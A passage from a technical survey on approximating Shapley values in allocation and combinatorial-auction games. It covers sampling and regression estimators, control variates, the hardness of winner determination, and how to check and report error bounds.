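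Experiments on eight data sets compared Leverage SHAP's estimates with exact values from tree-based models. With ten worths evaluated per player, its error was on average about half that of an optimised KernelSHAP. In ablation experiments, paired sampling alone reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more.

However, the guarantee covers the overall fit and the total squared error, not the percentage error in each agent's value. The error grows as the game gets further from additive. *Shapley Values* also points out that, when a game consists of separate parts, paired orders keep the parts separate but paired regression does not. An allocation game should therefore be split into components before any regression.

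### Averaging worths instead of contributions

An agent's Shapley value is also the average worth of coalitions with the agent minus the average worth of the same coalitions without it. For agent 1, these averages are 59/6 and 6. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) estimates the two averages separately. Its first algorithm, SVARM, draws coalitions from two distributions. Each coalition from one distribution updates the first average of every member, and each coalition from the other updates the second average of every non-member.

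The drawback is that worths vary much more than marginal contributions. For agent 1, the two worths have variances of 6.3 and 21.3, so the difference between one sample of each has a variance of 27.6, compared with 6.31 for a marginal contribution.

*Stratified SVARM* corrects for this by keeping separate averages for each coalition size. It computes the values of all coalitions of size 1, n − 1 and n exactly, then uses each sampled coalition to update the estimates for all agents. In the four-agent example, only the six coalitions of two agents are left to sample.

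Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of evaluated worths, the variance of their estimates grows with the logarithm of the number of players, while the known bound for random orders grows linearly. Their result assumes that the variance of the worths doesn't grow with the number of players. In an allocation game, worths grow with the number of goods, while an agent's contribution never exceeds its worth alone.

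They tested the algorithms on six games with 100 repetitions each. Two of the games are close relatives of the ones studied here:

- The *airport game* has 100 players, and a coalition is worth the largest number that any member holds. This is an allocation game with a single good, which the agents value at 1 to 10.
- The *shoe game* has 25 players with a left shoe and 25 with a right shoe, and a coalition is worth its number of complete pairs. This is a matching game, and every player's Shapley value is 1/2.

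Stratified SVARM was clearly more accurate than KernelSHAP and sampling independent random orders on the synthetic games. On three 14-player explanation games, a version that never draws the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP.

The tests did not include pairing each order with its reverse, which would have given the exact Shapley values in the shoe game from a single pair. A player adds 1 if more shoes of the other kind than of its own kind have arrived before it. This happens in either an order or its reverse, but never in both, so every player's average over the pair is exactly 1/2.

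### What an arbitrary coalition costs

Regression and SVARM use coalitions that are largely unrelated, so they cannot compute each worth by updating the previous one with a single search. Each worth instead takes about n/2 searches.

Suppose a test allows 40 worths per player, which is enough to sample 40 orders. In the Sapienza component, the same number of worths would cover 27,400 separate coalitions, but constructing them takes as many searches as about 13,700 orders. With equal numbers of searches, sampling random orders would therefore get about 340 times as many samples as the test assumes, which reduces its squared error by the same factor.

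Taking the coalitions from a random order keeps the fast update. The first c agents of the order form a random coalition of size c, and each size occurs once per order, which is the mix of sizes that Leverage SHAP uses. Reversing the order supplies the complements. The regression can be fitted to these worths without extra matching computation, but Musco and Witter's proof does not apply because coalitions from the same order are not independent.

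*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) reuses a coalition in a way that suits allocation games better. It measures what every agent adds to the same coalition, removing the agent first if it is already a member. If the program draws the coalition's size from 0 to n with equal probability, each agent's expected contribution is its Shapley value. Building the coalition takes about n/2 searches and testing the agents takes n more, so a sample needs about 1.5 times as many searches as an order.

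The advantage of using a common coalition is in comparing two agents to decide which should get more. The difference between the contributions of agents 1 and 2 has a variance of 5.3 with a common coalition, compared with 22 in a random order, where one agent must come before the other.

### Sampling only the difference from a simpler game

A *control variate* is a quantity that resembles the one being estimated and whose average is already known. For Shapley values, it can be a simpler game f. By additivity,

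$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f).$$

The program computes the first term exactly and samples only the second. *ShaplEIG* (2026) lists two requirements for such a substitute game. Its Shapley values must be easy to compute even with many players, and the estimates must equal the true values once the program has evaluated all coalitions. Sampling the difference meets the second requirement for any f.

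An easy choice for f is the game in which every agent can take any number of goods. In the four-agent example, its Shapley values are 3, 5, 3 and 1. Agent 1 adds 6 in this game if agent 2 has not arrived, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this amount from agent 1's contribution in the original game reduces the variance from 6.31 to 2.31 and needs no additional search.

Splitting a large group into small ones gives a closer substitute. If agent 4 had its own copy of Z, agents 1, 2 and 3 would form a separate game with Shapley values 13/3, 13/3 and 10/3. The copy changes only the worth of the full group, raising it from 12 to 14. In any order, the last agent's marginal contribution is therefore 2 lower in the original game than in the substitute, and everyone else's is the same. Agent 1 is last in a quarter of the orders, so its average difference is −1/2 and its value in the original game is 13/3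 − 1/2 = 23/6.

The variance of that difference is 0.75. The program has to follow both games along the same order, which takes up to two searches per arrival, so the variance should be doubled to 1.5 before comparing it with 6.31. The approach suits large components made of small clusters joined by a few shared goods. The copies can't raise any coalition's worth by more than their total value, so the substitute game stays close to the real one if the program copies only a few goods of low value.

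Control variates matter even more for estimators that use worths directly. Suppose a program draws a size c from 0 to 4 and then a random coalition of that size. To estimate agent 1's value, it multiplies the coalition's worth by 5/c if agent 1 is a member and by −5/(4 − c) if not. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance depends heavily on what the program subtracts from each worth before multiplying.

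| Subtracted from each worth | Variance for agent 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 420 |
| The constant 8.4 | 52 |
| The sum of the members' Shapley values | 38 |
| That sum plus 2.4 | 7.9 |

Subtracting the same constant from every coalition's value leaves all Shapley values unchanged, because the constant cancels out of every marginal contribution. *Adalina* (2026) uses a constant as the simplest control variate and estimates the best one while it samples. For the same reason, subtracting a constant does not improve estimates based on random orders.

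Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a substitute game to the sampled worths, compute its Shapley values exactly, and use the errors of the fit to correct them. The fitted function can be additive or a collection of decision trees, and its Shapley values are quick to compute in both cases.

If the program fits and corrects on the same samples, the estimates are biased. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the samples into ten parts and correcting on each part with a function fitted on the other nine. With an additive function and no cross-fitting, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

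### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Witter and colleagues compared their estimators with older ones on eight explanation data sets, with 40 worths per player and at least ten runs each. When there were fewer than 30 features, they explained neural networks and computed the true values by trying every coalition. When there were more, they used decision trees and an exact method for computing their values. The table gives the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values, averaged over the data sets. The last column is the square root of that figure, which is easier to read as a percentage error.

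| Estimator | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Regression-adjusted, decision trees | 0.000135 | 1.2% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000457 | 2.1% |
| Regression-adjusted, additive | 0.000535 | 2.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000876 | 3.0% |
| Random orders | 0.00148 | 3.8% |

The tree version was the most accurate on average, but it was less accurate than KernelSHAP with very few samples. The larger games were built from decision trees, which probably favours an estimator that fits trees.

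Sampling random orders had 11 times the squared error of the best method. In an allocation game with n agents, it would get about n/2 times as many samples from the same number of searches. If the error ratios carried over, it would have the lowest error in any group with more than about 22 agents. Trying every coalition is still feasible with 22 agents.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) introduces EASE, an estimator that also fits a substitute game and adapts how it draws coalitions. Two versions of EASE had the lowest average error scores on a synthetic game with 40 players, and the paper also tests them on six real-world games. Computing exact values was infeasible for the games with 50 players, so the paper used a separate estimate based on 4,000 worths per player as the reference. This comparison can't measure errors smaller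 than those of the reference.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) tests three estimators, one of them stratified, against a formula that approximates the Shapley value when there are many players. All three estimates came closer to the formula's values as the number of players grew. This supports the formula for large data sets but does not show which estimator is closest to the exact values.

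### Which method suits which instance

| Instance | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large component of an allocation game | Random orders with their reverses | Never worse than independent orders, same work, same guarantees |
| The same, with thousands of orders | Orthogonal sets of orders | Better than reversed pairs in tests on explanation games, but without a proof for allocation games |
| Small clusters joined by a few shared goods | Copy the shared goods, solve the clusters exactly, sample the difference | Only the effect of the copies is random |
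| One agent with few neighbours | Stratify by the number of neighbours who came earlier | Most other agents hardly affect the contribution |
| Comparison between particular agents | Test all agents against the same coalition | The agents' errors partly cancel |
| Matching game | Random orders, with reversal only if a trial run shows lower variance | Reversal can double the variance |
| Each worth needs a slow, separate computation | Leverage SHAP with paired coalitions, or regression adjustment with trees if there are enough samples | Each worth helps to estimate every agent's value |

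## When one coalition's worth is itself hard to compute

All the methods so far use the worth of coalitions, and most compute it thousands of times. Each computation is quick if an agent's value for a set of goods is the sum of their separate values, because finding the best assignment is then a matching problem. If the value of a bundle can differ from that sum, finding the best assignment for even one coalition can be NP-hard.

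*Combinatorial auctions* let bidders bid on combinations of goods, because the value of a bundle can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions* (Sandholm, 2002) gives electricity, radio spectrum, trucking services and airport landing slots as examples. A trucking company may pay more for a round trip than for the two trips separately.

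### Three bidders and two goods

In the earlier example of three agents with bundle values, agent A will pay 10 for goods L and R together but nothing for either alone, agent B will pay 6 for L, and agent C will pay 6 for R. B and C together are worth 12, and so are all three agents. A alone is worth 10, and so is A with either B or C.

| Agent | Joining nobody | Joining one agent | Joining both others | Shapley value |
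|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4, 4 | 0 | 14/3 |
| B | 6 | 0 (after A), 6 (after C) | 2 | 11/3 |
| C | 6 | 0 (after A), 6 (after B) | 2 | 11/3 |

C adds 0 to A alone but 2 to A and B together, so the game doesn't have decreasing marginals.

If the three agents own the goods in common, B and C get one good each and pay 7/3 each, and A receives 14/3. In an auction the money goes to a seller, who would object to selling the goods to B and C for a total of 14/3 when A would pay 10. Bosshard and Seuken (2021), in *Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules*, therefore use these payments only as a starting point and look for the closest payments that add up to 10, which are 5 each.

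A widely used rule starts instead from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, in which each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders. Here the VCG payments are 4 each, so the result is again 5 each. But if B bids 7 instead of 6, its payment rises to 5.50 under the VCG-based rule and to 5.25 under the Shapley-based rule, so B has less reason to understate its value under the Shapley-based rule. Bosshard and Seuken analysed only this three-bidder setting and found that the advantage can disappear when a bid is very low compared with A's.

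### Why the best assignment is hard to find

*Winner determination* is the problem of choosing which bids to accept so that no two accepted bids share a good and the total is as high as possible. Lehmann, O’Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, show that it is NP-hard even if each bidder wants only one bundle. They start from an arbitrary graph:

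1. Every edge becomes a good.
2. Every node becomes a bidder, who offers 1 for the bundle of all the edges that touch the node.

Two bidders can both win only if no edge joins their nodes, so the highest total is the size of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Finding that size is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. With n bids, accepting only the highest one gives at least 1/n of the best total. Sandholm shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best, for any ε > 0, unless NP = ZPP. ZPP contains the problems that randomized algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average, and few researchers expect it to equal NP.

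A better guarantee is possible when there are many more bids than goods. Lehmann and colleagues rank the bids by price divided by the square root of the number of goods in the bundle, then go down the list and accept every bid that doesn't conflict with one already accepted. With m goods, this guarantees at least 1/√m of the best total. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time method can guarantee 1/m^(1/2−ε) of the best total unless NP = ZPP. For 100 goods, the guarantee is only a tenth of the best total, but Lehmann and colleagues cite experiments in which the method did much better.

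Some patterns of bids are easy. Sandholm lists several, which apply directly to Shapley values if each agent wants a single bundle:

- If no bundle has more than two goods, the problem is a matching problem with the goods as nodes and the bids as edges. It is NP-complete once bundles can have three goods.
- If the goods lie in a row, such as time slots or plots along a road, and every bundle consists of consecutive goods, the time needed grows in proportion to the number of goods and bids.

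Any coalition's bids fit the pattern if the whole group's bids do, so every worth is then quick to compute.

### Few goods, or a good search program

When there are few goods, a single table can give the worth of every coalition formed as agents arrive in a given order. For every set of goods, the table lists the most that the agents so far could get from that set. When an agent arrives, the program tries every way of splitting each set between the newcomer and the others. Each good can go to the newcomer, go to the others or lie outside the set, so an update takes about 3^m steps for m goods. Sandholm describes a similar method for a single auction and puts its practical limit at about 20 to 30 goods. If the newcomer wants only one bundle, an update needs at most 2^m comparisons.

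*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes a planned US auction of 12 spectrum licences, which bidders could combine into 4,095 bundles. Updating the table for 12 goods takes about 531,000 steps each time a bidder joins, so an order of 40 bidders takes about 21 million steps.

For more goods, the usual approach is a search program. Sandholm's program combines only bundles that received bids, which for 100 goods are a tiny fraction of the more than 10³⁰ possible bundles. Such programs find the exact optimum for most real auctions, though they can be slow on some instances.

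Computing Shapley values requires many such searches. With 40 agents, an error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, the Chernoff formula gives about 431,000 random orders, which require computing about 17 million worths. At one second per worth, this takes about 200 days on one processor. With 12 goods, the table method would take about a day at 100 million steps per second.

### What the Shapley values inherit

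The Shapley values add up to v(N), so approximating all of them is at least as hard as approximating v(N). If every agent's estimate were between 1/k of its Shapley value and the full value, the estimates would add up to between v(N)/k and v(N). No polynomial-time method can guarantee such an approximation of v(N) for k = m^(1/2−ε), so none can guarantee it for all the Shapley values either. This limit also holds for methods that estimate the values without producing an assignment, because the underlying theorem, by Johan Håstad, applies to estimating the size of the best solution.

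When the approximation factor k depends only on the number of agents n, a trivial estimate is close to the best possible. An agent's Shapley value is at least 1/n of its worth alone and at most all of it, so dividing that worth by n gives an estimate within a factor of n. If each agent wants one bundle, there are as many bids as agents, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of n^(1−ε).

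The limit applies to estimating all the Shapley values at once. A single agent's value can still be easy to compute. For example, if an agent's bundle overlaps with nobody else's, its Shapley value is its own bid.

### What still works when the worths are exact

If a program can compute every coalition's worth exactly, sampling random orders keeps its percentage guarantee. The derivation requires an agent's contribution to lie between 0 and the agent's worth on its own. This holds even without decreasing marginals, because an agent joining a coalition never adds more than the value of the goods it receives. The only assumption is that extra goods never make a bundle worth less.

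Some of the other tools do need decreasing marginals:

- **The range in Hoeffding's formula.** C is worth 6 alone and adds 2 to both others, which would give a range of 4. But C can also add 0, so the true range is 6. An agent's worth alone is always a safe choice for the range.
- **The single-agent test.** Suppose one agent will pay 2 for three goods together, and three others will pay 1 for one good each. Each small bidder is worth 1 alone and adds 1 to all the others, so the test would give it a value of 1. The true value is 3/4, because a small bidder adds nothing if the large one is there and another small one is missing.
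- **The bounds from neighbours and the guarantee for reversed orders.** Their proofs use decreasing marginals at every step.

### Where decreasing marginals end

The precise boundary is the *substitutes* property. A valuation has it if raising the prices of some goods never makes the agent stop wanting a good whose price hasn't changed. A's valuation in the three-agent example lacks this property. A wants both L and R when they cost 4 each, but wants neither if the price of L rises to 7.

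Ausubel and Milgrom, in *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, consider auctions with at least four bidders and a set of permitted valuations that includes all additive ones, in which a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. They show that bidders always have decreasing marginals if and only if every permitted valuation has the substitutes property. In their game, a coalition without the seller is worth nothing, and a coalition with the seller is worth the same as its bidders are in an allocation game, so the result carries over to allocation games.

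The theorem is about sets of valuations, so a particular game with complements can still have decreasing marginals. The substitutes property covers the allocation games in the earlier sections, where values are additive up to a limit on the number of goods. *When Are Welfare Guarantees Robust?* (2016) notes that finding the best assignment is also tractable for substitutes. Sampling random orders is therefore still an FPRAS for the whole class, and the tools that need decreasing marginals still apply.

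It is not enough for each agent's values to be *submodular*, meaning that an extra good is never worth more to an agent who already has more goods. Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 draft used this weaker property to define substitutes, but the following example shows why it fails. Agent E has submodular values, with any one of the goods P, Q and R worth 4, P and Q together worth 8, any other pair worth 6, and all three worth 8. Agent F will pay 4 for P, agent G will pay 4 for Q, and agent H will pay 2 for R.

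| Coalition | Worth | One best assignment |
|---|---|---|
| {E,H} | 10 | P and Q to E, R to H |
| {E,F,H} | 10 | P and Q to E, R to H |
| {E,G,H} | 10 | P and Q to E, R to H |
| all four | 12 | P to F, Q to G, R to E |

G adds 0 to E and H but 2 to E, F and H.

Finding the best assignment is also harder for submodular valuations than for substitutes. *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (2011) shows that polynomial-time methods can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best value, or about 63%, and that none can guarantee more unless P = NP. Because the Shapley values sum to the best value, the same limit applies to estimating all of them.

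When goods are complements, the guarantee depends on how many of them interact. *Combinatorial Auctions with Restricted Complements* (2012) covers valuations in which goods gain extra value only in groups of at most r. It shows that a polynomial-time method can guarantee 1/r of the best value and that no such method can do much better. *A Unifying Hierarchy of Valuations with Complements and Substitutes* (2014) also allows for substitutes. It measures the degree of complementarity by a number k and gives a method that guarantees 1/(k + 1) of the best value.

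### When the worths are slightly wrong

A program that can't compute all the coalitions' worths exactly may still approximate them well. If each approximate worth is within η of the true worth, an agent's marginal contribution is off by at most 2η, because it is the difference between two worths. The Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is also off by at most 2η.

If the program reports the value of an assignment it has found, each worth can be too low by up to η but never too high. Two such errors differ by at most η, so the bound is half as large.

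Search programs often stop when the best assignment found is within a chosen percentage of a proven upper limit. Suppose the goods are worth 1,000 in total to 200 agents and the program stops at 1%. The computed worth of the whole group can then be 10 too low. The average Shapley value is 5, so the error for one agent could be twice the average share. Keeping the error within 5% of the average share would require computing every coalition's worth to within 0.25, which is 0.025% of the total.

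Errors this large occur only if the program does consistently better or worse when a particular agent is present. If all worths are 1% too low, every Shapley value is also 1% too low. If the error depends only on the size of the coalition, each agent's value is off by the error for the whole group divided by the number of agents, or 10/200 = 0.05. An agent with many overlapping bids is more of a concern, since its presence may make the search harder and the errors larger. Drawing more random orders doesn't remove such an error, because the error shifts the average itself.

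### When a quick rule replaces the search

Simple rules for choosing bids can distort Shapley values. Suppose a program accepts the highest bid first. With A, B and C present, it accepts A's bid of 10 and must then reject the other two. Without A, it accepts B's and C's bids of 6 each, for a total of 12. A's marginal contribution to B and C is therefore −2, although adding an agent never lowers a coalition's true worth. The program computes Shapley values of 4, 3 and 3 instead of 14/3, 11/3 and 11/3.

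Ranking the bids by price per good gives the right total but worse Shapley values. B and C offer 6 per good and A offers 5, so the program finds the best assignment when all three agents are present. But when only A and B are present, it accepts B's bid of 6 and rejects A's bid of 10 for two goods.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best assignment | 14/3 | 11/3 | 11/3 | 12 |
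| Highest bid first | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Highest price per good first | 10/3 | 13/3 | 13/3 | 12 |

The last method ranks A below B and C, although A has the highest true value. Its values add up to 12, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Lehmann and colleagues give a similar example in which the rule ranks bids by price per good. Red bids 10 for the first of two goods, Green bids 19 for both and Blue bids 8 for the second. The rule accepts Red and Blue for 18, but without Red it would accept Green for 19, so Red's marginal contribution is −1. The VCG formula would charge Red 11 for a good it values at 10.

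A program can prevent negative contributions by keeping the previous assignment whenever the new one is worse, since the previous one is still possible after another agent arrives. The worth it uses for a coalition then depends on the order in which the agents arrive, but that worth is still the value of a possible assignment, so the bound of η still applies.

### Learning from recorded worths

Sometimes nobody can compute worths at all, and we know only what some past coalitions achieved. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, give the example of dividing a phone's battery use among its apps. The phone records how much power the apps used together, but not what every other combination would have used.

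How accurately the Shapley values can be estimated depends on which coalitions appear in the data. If they are random coalitions with every size equally likely, as in the sampling methods above, the recorded worths are enough to estimate the Shapley values as accurately as one likes. If every coalition is equally likely, almost all of them contain about half of the agents, so the data provide little information about very small or very large coalitions.

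Balkanski and colleagues prove how much this matters for games with decreasing marginals in which no agent ever lowers a coalition's worth. They measure the decrease by the *curvature* κ, the smallest number such that every agent, when it joins all the others, adds at least (1 − κ) times its worth alone. From the worths of coalitions drawn uniformly at random, one can estimate the Shapley values to within a factor of √(1 − κ), and no method can guarantee a better factor from such samples. If κ = 0.5, so that every agent adds at least half its worth alone, the estimates are between about 71% and 141% of the true values.

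The method first subtracts the average worth of coalitions without the agent from the average worth of those with it. This difference approximates the Banzhaf value. Apart from a small sampling error, the Shapley value is between 1 − κ/2 and (1 − κ/2)/(1 − κ) times the difference. For κ = 0.5, these factors are 0.75 and 1.5, and the method multiplies the difference by about 1.06 to balance the possible overestimate and underestimate.

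In the original four-agent example, no agent adds anything to the other three, so κ is 1 and there is no guarantee. A variant of Balkanski and colleagues' proof shows that random coalitions can fail to distinguish agents with very different Shapley values. Suppose 50 agents want only a good worth 100, and 50 others want only a good worth 1, so their Shapley values are 2 and 0.02. Any coalition with agents from both groups is worth 101. The chance that a random coalition lacks one of the groups is about 2 in 10¹⁵, so even a million records would almost certainly not show which agents want the valuable good. If all coalition sizes were equally likely, about one coalition in 51 would contain no agent who wants the valuable good.

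Someone who knows which agents want which goods can find these values immediately, so in an allocation game it is better to record the agents' interests than the worths of past coalitions.

Balkanski and colleagues also propose a *data-dependent Shapley value*, which one can estimate accurately from coalitions drawn from any distribution. It divides each recorded worth equally among the members of the coalition and averages the results. If all eight coalitions of A, B and C are equally likely, A gets 3 and the other two get 21/8 each. These add up to 8.25, the average worth of a coalition, rather than the whole group's 12. An agent who adds nothing to any coalition still gets a share of the worth of each one it belongs to, so the measure lacks the Shapley value's null player property.

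## Checking and reporting the estimates

Exact values are usually unavailable for a large component, so a faulty program can produce plausible estimates without anyone noticing. Five tests that need little computation catch most faults, but each misses some.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates add up to v(N) before any rescaling | Wrong weights or a wrong divisor | Imprecise estimates |
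| The estimates match exact values on small components | Wrong weights, wrong worths | Faults that occur only in large groups |
| The estimates lie inside the deterministic bounds | Wrong worths, very large noise | Errors smaller than the gap between the bounds |
| Identical agents get nearly equal estimates | Too few orders | Faults that affect both agents equally |
| Independent runs agree | Too few orders, threads that share a seed | Errors that every run repeats |

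### What the total can and can't show

When a program samples random orders, the contributions in each order add up to v(N), so the estimates have the right total after a single order. The same can happen when a program samples coalitions. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) describes an estimator that weights randomly drawn coalitions so that its estimates are correct on average and always add up to v(N). Suppose it draws only the coalition {1,2}, which is worth 10 in the four-agent example. Each agent starts with 12/4 = 3. There are 14 possible coalitions and this one has a weight of 1/12, so the estimator adds 14 × 10/12 for each member and subtracts the same amount for each non-member. Agents 1 and 2 get about 14.67 each and agents 3 and 4 get about −8.67 each, and the total is still 12.

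A wrong total, however, proves there is an error. For example, a program that copied the faulty loop counter from Lupia and colleagues' printed algorithm would draw only 1/n of the intended orders but still divide by the intended number, so its estimates for the example would add up to about 3. Rescaling the estimates at the end so that they add up to v(N), as their own program does, would hide this error.

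### Comparing agents, components and runs

After the shrinking steps, the Sapienza data had 158 small components whose exact values can be computed quickly, so they are good test cases for a sampler. The large component can also provide test cases, because an agent's exact value is known when its upper and lower bounds are equal.

Identical agents have equal Shapley values but rarely get equal estimates. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed this for identical pieces of training data in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*. They replace the exact fairness properties with approximate ones that should all hold together with a stated probability. Under one of these, if an agent never adds less than another and sometimes adds more, its estimate should not be lower than the other's by more than the allowed errors.

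In an allocation game with common values, such pairs are easy to find. If one agent's list includes every good on another's, and the first agent can hold at least as many goods, its Shapley value can't be lower. In the example, agent 3 can use Y and Z and agent 4 can use only Z, so agent 3's estimate should not be clearly below agent 4's.

The estimates for identical agents differ by chance, and the size of the difference depends on how the agents' contributions vary together. In a random order, the difference between the contributions of agents 1 and 2 has a variance of 22. After 1,000 orders, the difference between their estimates therefore has a standard error of 0.15, so a gap of 0.3 is normal and a gap of 0.6 suggests a fault. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of only 0.11, because one agent tends to add less when the other adds more. *Token Noise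 and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which uses Shapley values to audit choice experiments simulated with language models, avoids this mistake by computing the difference within each order first.

Two independent runs should differ by about 1.4 standard errors. If 24 threads start from the same seed, they all draw the same orders, and the true error is about five times the reported error. Runs with different seeds will then tend to differ by much more than the reported error predicts.

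### Drawing coalitions uniformly

A common mistake is to draw each agent's coalitions with equal probability. This estimates the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value.

| Agent | Shapley value | Uniform coalitions | Uniform coalitions, rescaled to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 4.25 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 3.83 | 4.25 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Total | 12 | 13.5 | 12 |

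Before rescaling, the mistake shows in the total, which is 13.5 instead of 12. The rescaled values add up to 12, lie within the bounds (7/3 and 4 for agent 3), are equal for agents 1 and 2, and are the same in every run, so only a comparison with the exact values reveals the mistake.

The mistake matters more for agents with many neighbours. In a random order, an agent with 19 neighbours arrives before all of them with probability 1/20, but a uniformly drawn coalition contains none of them with probability 1/524,288. The program therefore almost never samples what the agent adds when none of its neighbours are present.

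Lupia and colleagues write that their faster program draws uniformly distributed random subsets of the other agents. Taken literally, this procedure would estimate the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. The wording may be loose, since they cite Maleki and colleagues, whose algorithm draws random orders, and their estimates were within 10% of the exact values in the small test games.

Those tests are inconclusive, though, because the sample for a researcher could be as small as 45 random orders. At that size, agent 1's estimate has a standard error of 0.37, close to the 0.42 gap between its Shapley and Banzhaf values. An agent's two values can also be equal in sparse games, for example when only one other agent affects its contribution.

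A better test uses many agents who want the same good. If ten agents all want a single good worth 10, each has a Shapley value of 1, but sampling coalitions uniformly would give each about 0.02. The test has to come before the estimates are rescaled to sum to 10, because rescaling would turn 0.02 into 1 and hide the error.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022) explains that when coalitions are drawn uniformly, every draw can update every agent's estimate, because the coalitions with agent i are uniformly distributed, and so are those without it. The paper proves that this simple scheme does not extend to the Shapley value. Reweighting can correct the probabilities, but the weights become enormous. For the 685 researchers, the empty coalition's weight would be around 10²⁰³.

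### Stopping when the estimates look stable

*Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) describes the common practice of sampling until the average "has empirically converged". Estimates can look stable long before they are accurate. Suppose 100 agents want only the same good, worth 100 to each, so that each has a Shapley value of 1. A particular agent has a 61% chance of never arriving first in 50 random orders. If it never does, its running average and estimated standard error stay at 0 throughout. Comparing identical agents exposes the problem, because after 50 orders at least half of them have an estimate of 0 and the rest have 2 or more.

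An interval's stated confidence level is no longer guaranteed if the program calculates an interval after every order and stops at the first one that is narrow enough. A 99% interval has a 1% chance of missing the true value at one fixed sample size, but the chance that at least one interval misses it grows as more are calculated. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct intervals that are all correct at the same time with a chosen probability, so the program can stop after any order.

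One version of their method has a simple form when there are far more possible orders than the program draws. If Hoeffding's formula requires t₀ orders for an error of ε, the margin after t orders is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(1 + \frac{t_0}{t}\right).$$

An agent with a range of 6 needed 12,033 orders for an error of 0.1, and the margin after that many orders is still 0.1. The margin is 0.25 after 3,000 orders and 0.0625 after 48,000, while Hoeffding's formula for a fixed sample gives 0.20 and 0.05.

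Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give an example in which seven people share a ride and get off at different points along one street. A variant that adapts to the observed variance needed 1,252 of the 5,040 possible orders to identify the person with the highest Shapley value. The cost of a group is the cost of its longest trip, so the step-by-step formula for a single good gives the exact values directly. The person who travels furthest has a value of 81.8, and the next person has 56.8.

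### Rescaling and the error it adds

Medians and estimates from separately sampled coalitions usually leave a gap between their total and v(N).

*FastSHAP* (2021) spreads the gap equally over all agents and proves that this reduces the sum of squared errors, though an individual estimate can get worse. For example, if the estimate for agent 1 is 1 too high and the other three are exact, spreading the gap lowers every estimate by 0.25, which puts agent 4's 17% too low.

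If every estimate was within ε of its true value, the adjusted estimates are within 2ε, so the reported error bound has to change. If the program instead multiplies all estimates by a common factor, as the one by Lupia and colleagues does, a 5% error bound becomes about 10.5%.

### Error bars for every agent

With m independent random orders, and X the contribution of agent i in each order t, the standard error of the estimate is

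$$\mathrm{se}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{m} (X_{i,t} - \hat\phi_i)^2}{m(m-1)}}.$$

In the four sampled orders shown earlier, agent 1 added 4, 6, 0 and 6, so its estimate is 4 with a standard error of 1.41. Agent 4 added 2, 2, 2 and 0, so its estimate is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. If the program uses each order together with its reverse, the average over the pair counts as one observation. Treating the two orders as independent would make agent 1's standard error about twice as large as it should be, and the tennis players' standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4.

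Reporting a single error bar for all agents can be misleading. After 1,000 sampled orders, the standard errors are about 0.079 for agents 1 and 2, 0.055 for agent 3 and 0.027 for agent 4. In the Sapienza run with a fixed error of 5, the relative error is 2.5% for a researcher with a value of 200 and 50% for one with a value of 10.

Zhou and colleagues allow each agent's estimate an error of up to a percentage of the agent's value plus a fixed amount, so the requirement can still be met when the value is close to zero. They also draw the next sample for the agent whose estimate is least certain by this measure. This saves little sampling in an allocation game, where one ordering of the agents provides a sample for every agent.

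The intervals also have to hold for all agents at once. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side misses the true value about 5% of the time, so about 34 of the 685 researchers would have true values outside their intervals. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) divides the failure chance by the number of players, as the sample-size formulas do. Under the bell-curve approximation, this widens the intervals for 685 researchers from 1.96 to about 4 standard errors on each side. Hoeffding's formula gives a proven interval, but usually a wider one. The 2026 paper allows for contributions between −R and R. Contributions in allocation games are never negative, so the range is at most half as large and the same guarantee takes at most a quarter of the orders.

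Anyone who publishes estimates should state:

- the number of orders, the seed, and whether the program paired each order with its reverse;
- the interval for each agent, whether the error is absolute or a percentage, and the chance that any interval fails;
- the total before rescaling and how the program closed the gap;
- the tolerance of the matching or search program, if it doesn't find exact optima.

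Errors in the coalitions' worths need their own term in the error bound. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) adds this term to the sampling error. If each worth can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the bound is the sampling error plus 0.2, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two worths.

When money depends on the result, the group should fix the seed before the run, for example by using a future lottery draw. Otherwise an administrator could try several seeds and keep the result they prefer.

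### When the noise matters for payments

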